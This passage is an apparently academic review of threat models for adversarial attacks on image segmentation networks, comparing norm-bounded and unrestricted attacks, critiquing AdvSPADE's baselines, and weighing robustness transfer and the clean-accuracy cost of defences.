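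There is a different objection to inferring that a model's features are flawed. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that neural networks on a synthetic high-dimensional dataset were nearly as robust in the $\ell_2$ norm as their test error allowed. Ordinary inaccuracy therefore explained the errors close to correctly classified points, and an adversary could reliably find these errors even when the test error was below $10^{-8}$. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable result exists for image datasets. Such a result might explain why small perturbations can flip some labels in a segmentation model that already mislabels 7% of pixels on clean photographs, but it is less obvious how it would explain a single invisible perturbation that makes practically every pixel wrong.

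### The case for unrestricted attacks

Supporters of unrestricted attacks hold that a robust model should correctly label any scene that people find easy to label. Most such scenes lie outside every small ball around a test image. The unrestricted definition includes any realistic image that fools the model, whether inside or outside these balls, so a test based on it should reveal more failures.

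*VENOM* (2025), another diffusion-based attack on classifiers, uses this definition and takes the correct labels from human judgement. It lists rotations, altered textures and entirely synthetic images among the permitted changes. Bouras and colleagues make a similar case for LiDAR scans, arguing that a large $\ell_\infty$ norm is not evidence of poor realism when the attacker has no budget. At a guidance strength of 6, their attack changed some values in the range image by almost 2, compared with 0.033 for SegPGD at its middle budget, but the two attacks had nearly the same realism score.

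However, allowing a larger set of images does not automatically make a better test. A generator produces only some of the images in the set, so a model that passes may still fail on others. Finding some error is also too easy, because an attacker can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack". This would rarely meet AdvSPADE's threshold of 95% wrong pixels, because models label most of an ordinary photograph correctly. But an attacker who only needs the model to miss a pedestrian can look for an unaltered photograph in which it does.

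The other reply concerns the oracle, because without agreement on the correct label map, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model failed or the map is wrong. It is also unclear how much of a failure the attack caused, since generated images can be hard for a model even without an attack, as plain SPADE images were.

A model that disagrees with a wrong label map may have made no error, but a mistake on an unfamiliar image is real. A car that mislabels an unusual street is in danger whether or not an attacker created the scene. Gilmer and colleagues similarly write that errors found by an adversary "are still just errors" and are worth removing if possible. Ordinary distribution shift therefore undermines claims about how much damage an attack adds, but not claims that the model fails on unfamiliar scenes.

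As a compromise, Gilmer and colleagues suggest choosing several families of content-preserving transformations and holding at least one out of training for testing. This suits segmentation well, because blur, light fog or a change in brightness usually leaves the correct label map unchanged. But random transformations are weaker than an attacker who searches for the worst case, so passing such a test is necessary for security but not sufficient.

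### The case for feasible attacks only

Many papers justify work on adversarial examples as a way to improve security. An attack threatens security only if somebody could carry it out, and a sensible attacker picks the easiest method that works. On this argument, robustness to an attack that nobody would choose does not improve security.

Gilmer and colleagues apply this reasoning to the stop sign, a common example in the literature. An attacker can knock the sign over without any knowledge of machine learning, and this works in any light and from any angle, whereas making a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual model. Wind also sometimes knocks signs over.

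Once the sign is gone, a segmentation model that labels the space as building or sky is correct. The car is in danger even though its label map contains no error, so a more robust model would not help. The designers instead have to make the car safe at intersections where a sign is missing.

The burglar who wants a surveillance system to detect no one in a room is a similar case. Someone who can perturb every frame of the video can probably also replace the frames with old footage of the empty room, which would require no knowledge of the model and would also deceive a guard watching the screen. Perturbing the frames would be better only if something prevented the burglar from replacing them.

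The reply is that a weakness can be worth knowing about even if nobody exploits it. Many of the perturbations that Rony and colleagues found would be lost in an ordinary image file, but they show that the model's label map can depend on differences from which a person learns nothing about the scene. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, adds in a footnote that such research can be useful basic science with later implications for security.

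Gilmer and colleagues largely accept this. They ask researchers either to assume a realistic attacker or to give a reason other than security for studying small perturbations. They therefore criticize the justification for the experiments more than the experiments themselves.

Feasibility also changes over time. For years, patches made for one segmentation model had little effect on others, so attacking an unknown model looked impractical. OmniPatch then reduced the performance of networks it was not trained on, though only in digital images. There is still little evidence from real streets, so an attack may look infeasible only because few people have tried it.

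### Did norm-bounded attacks barely work?

Shen and colleagues had a further motive for going beyond norm balls when they developed AdvSPADE. They believed that norm-bounded attacks had little effect on segmentation models, and attributed this to the models' inherent robustness, an idea they took from Arnab and colleagues. They supported it with tests of their own, in which the number of PGD steps depended on the budget $\epsilon$ on the 0–255 scale:

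$$\text{steps} = \min\big(\lfloor \epsilon + 4 \rfloor,\ \lceil 1.25\,\epsilon \rceil\big)$$

They used a step size of 1 for adversarial training in the same study. If they also used that step size here, a colour value that always moves in the same direction reaches the edge of the ball after about $\epsilon$ steps. The last column shows how many steps remain after that.

| Budget | PGD steps | Steps left at the edge |
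|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 32 | 36 | 4 |

The attack therefore had almost no opportunity to correct a bad first direction. Later attacks on segmentation models took 300 or 500 steps.

More steps alone would not have solved the problem, since Rony and colleagues' search with 40-step PGD often failed at any budget until they changed the loss. Their own attack made DeepLabV3+ misclassify 99% of the pixels in every Cityscapes image with perturbations below 0.55/255.

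Shen and colleagues' 2019 comparison left out DAG, a stronger norm-bounded attack from 2017 that they cite. In Rony and colleagues' tests, DAG made at least 99% of the pixels wrong on about 75% of Cityscapes images within a budget of 8/255. Under Shen and colleagues' looser threshold of 95%, PGD at the same budget succeeded on 22.2% of photographs, and AdvSPADE succeeded on 84.4% of generated images. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that much of AdvSPADE's advantage came from the choice of baseline.

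Their results also suggest that some attacks were failing. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model appears more robust to a more powerful attacker. In one configuration of AdvGAN, raising the budget from 8 to 32 increased the model's mIoU from 0.264 to 0.351. The larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does, so the worst-case mIoU cannot rise, and the attack must have missed more damaging images.

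AdvSPADE's reported gain of up to 41.0 percentage points over earlier attacks has the same weakness. The gain matches the difference between AdvSPADE's success rate and ten-step PGD's 43.4% on plain SPADE images.

The claim that norm-bounded attacks barely work is therefore wrong as a general statement about ordinarily trained segmentation models. Rony and colleagues did not test DRN-D-105, the Cityscapes network in Shen and colleagues' study, but nothing suggests that it would be an exception, since even ten-step PGD had reduced its mIoU almost to zero. This does not undermine AdvSPADE's other contribution, showing that a generator can produce street scenes that a model mislabels almost completely.

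### Does robustness carry over?

The choice of threat model would matter much less if training against one protected a model against the others. Shen and colleagues tested this by training their two networks against PGD with a budget of 8, ten steps and a step size of 1. They then attacked the trained networks with PGD at the same settings and with AdvSPADE. The table shows the mIoU under each attack.

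| Network | Training | PGD, photographs | PGD, SPADE images | AdvSPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN-D-105 (Cityscapes) | ordinary | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| DRN-D-105 (Cityscapes) | PGD | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.033 |
| UPerNet-101 (ADE20K) | ordinary | 0.070 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| UPerNet-101 (ADE20K) | PGD | 0.239 | 0.197 | 0.024 |

PGD training appears to protect a model inside the ball and hardly at all outside it. For DRN-D-105, the fairest comparison is between the trained network's scores of 0.225 on perturbed SPADE images and 0.033 on AdvSPADE's images, because both sets of images are generated. The higher score on SPADE images also means that the network cannot be failing on AdvSPADE's images merely because a generator made them.

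The inference is weakened by the possibility that the network may not have been robust inside the ball either. Training and testing used the same ten-step attack, and a model can learn to resist one weak attack without resisting stronger ones, as DDC-AT did. If the trained DRN-D-105 did the same, it would have had no robustness to carry over, so its collapse under AdvSPADE would not show whether robustness inside the ball extends beyond it.

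Other evidence suggests that PGD training may have produced some real robustness. Halmosi and colleagues trained two Cityscapes networks only on images attacked with PGD, and these kept a pooled mIoU of about 0.16 under all ten attacks. If the true score for DRN-D-105 were also near 0.16, it would still be well above 0.033, and the conclusion would hold in a weaker form. But Shen and colleagues do not say what share of their training images they attacked, and Halmosi and colleagues found that whether any robustness remains depends on that share.

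It is also unclear whether Shen and colleagues trained a new generator against each PGD-trained network or reused images made for the ordinary network. New generators are more likely, because the score was as low as 0.033, and reused images had lowered the mIoU of other Cityscapes networks by only about 0.15. If they did train new generators, AdvSPADE adapted to the defence, which a fixed set of images could not do.

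The reverse experiment is even less conclusive. After Shen and colleagues trained DRN-D-105 on AdvSPADE images, PGD succeeded on only 1.8% of images, which they took as a gain in robustness to an unfamiliar attack. But an attack probably counts as successful here only if more than 95% of pixels are wrong, and a model's mIoU can collapse well before that. Without an mIoU or a stronger attack, we can't tell how much the training helped. A further test would be to train a new generator against this network, since a defender can learn to recognise a fixed generator's images.

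Research on image classifiers gives firmer evidence that robustness often fails to carry over to other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The defence was designed for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. When they changed only background pixels, leaving every digit readable, the defended model had 0% accuracy. A simpler attack, which drew a random line across the image, found an error in a median of six attempts. A larger perturbation budget could not have solved the problem, because a ball big enough to include the background changes would also contain images of other digits.

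More recent work finds that robustness does not always carry over even between norm-bounded attacks. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares defences under several norms and concludes that adversarial training works only against the kinds of attack used in training, although robustness carried over better between different attacks with the same norm and budget. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, separately trained robust models did substantially worse when the test budget differed from the training budget. It proposes a single model that takes the expected budget as an extra input.

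For segmentation, the broadest recent evidence comes from *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 76 models. It compares each model's mIoU under norm-bounded attacks with its worst mIoU under 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and fog. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255 made almost every model fail completely, so the scores were too similar to show whether models more robust to these attacks also handled corruptions better. Scores varied more under $\ell_2$ attacks, and models that withstood these attacks better also tended to handle corruptions better, but the relationship was not strong.

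This correlation does not show that training against attacks would help with fog. More accurate models tended to do better on both tests, so general quality may explain some of the correlation. The attacks also ran for only 20 steps, so the scores are upper bounds on worst-case performance. The benchmark's developers conclude that making models more robust to attacks may not make them more robust to corruptions, and that each needs deliberate work.

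### Which threat model for which purpose

Small norm-bounded attacks are the most useful starting point for diagnosis. The correct label map stays the same, so an evaluator can attribute a changed prediction to the model and study which classes or regions fail first. The budget should be small enough that models' scores differ, since nearly every ordinary model scores zero at 8/255. Unrestricted attacks are better for discovering unfamiliar scenes that a model cannot handle. These attacks don't need to represent a real attacker for this purpose, but people have to check the labels of the resulting images.

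Certification requires a mathematically defined set of images. Norm balls, patches of limited size and rotations within a fixed range qualify, but "all realistic street scenes" does not, because nobody can write down a rule for which images belong. A certificate's relevance depends on the set it covers, and the radii that researchers can currently certify for segmentation are too small to cover what most real attackers can do.

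A security analysis of a deployed system has to begin with the attacker. The designers need to know what an attacker would gain, whether the attacker can alter the digital image or only the scene, how many attempts are possible, and whether a person is watching. They can then choose a criterion for a successful attack that fits these facts, such as causing the system to miss a pedestrian. Sometimes the best defence is outside the model. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a phone that unlocks by face recognition and uses a depth map as well as an ordinary picture.

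Security also depends on how often attacks happen, because most adversarial training lowers performance on clean images. Gilmer and colleagues warn that extra errors on ordinary inputs should count as a loss of security unless there is a good argument otherwise. In a section of the paper giving his own view, Goodfellow recommends weighing performance with and without an attacker according to the conditions expected in use. In one classification example, a defended model was preferable only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs.

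The same calculation works for segmentation. Suppose a defence lowers the clean score by $c$ and raises the score under attack by $g$. It improves the average score if the share of attacked images exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The next table applies this formula to results from Halmosi and colleagues at a budget of 8/255. The ordinary models all scored 0.00% under attack, so $g$ equals the defended model's score. The UPerNet is the smaller of the two PIR-AT models.

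| Defended model | Dataset and score | Clean: ordinary / defended | Defended, under attack | $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, PIR-AT | Pascal VOC, accuracy on object pixels | 88.21% / 86.39% | 52.99% | 3.3% |
| UPerNet, PIR-AT | Pascal VOC, per-image mIoU without background | 43.10% / 42.29% | 7.31% | 10.0% |
| DeepLabV3, SegPGD images only | Cityscapes, pixel accuracy | 93.08% / 84.04% | 68.76% | 11.6% |
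| PSPNet, SegPGD images only | Pascal VOC, per-image mIoU | 70.70% / 36.10% | 13.31% | 72.2% |

For the PSPNet model, the defence is worthwhile only if nearly three-quarters of all images come from an attacker. The threshold for PIR-AT is much lower, but it triples when the score gives more weight to small objects. A stronger attack would lower $g$ and raise every threshold in the table. The thresholds also assume an attacker with white-box access who perturbs the digital image within 8/255. $g$ might be much smaller against an attacker who puts up a poster or waits for fog, while the loss on clean images would be the same.
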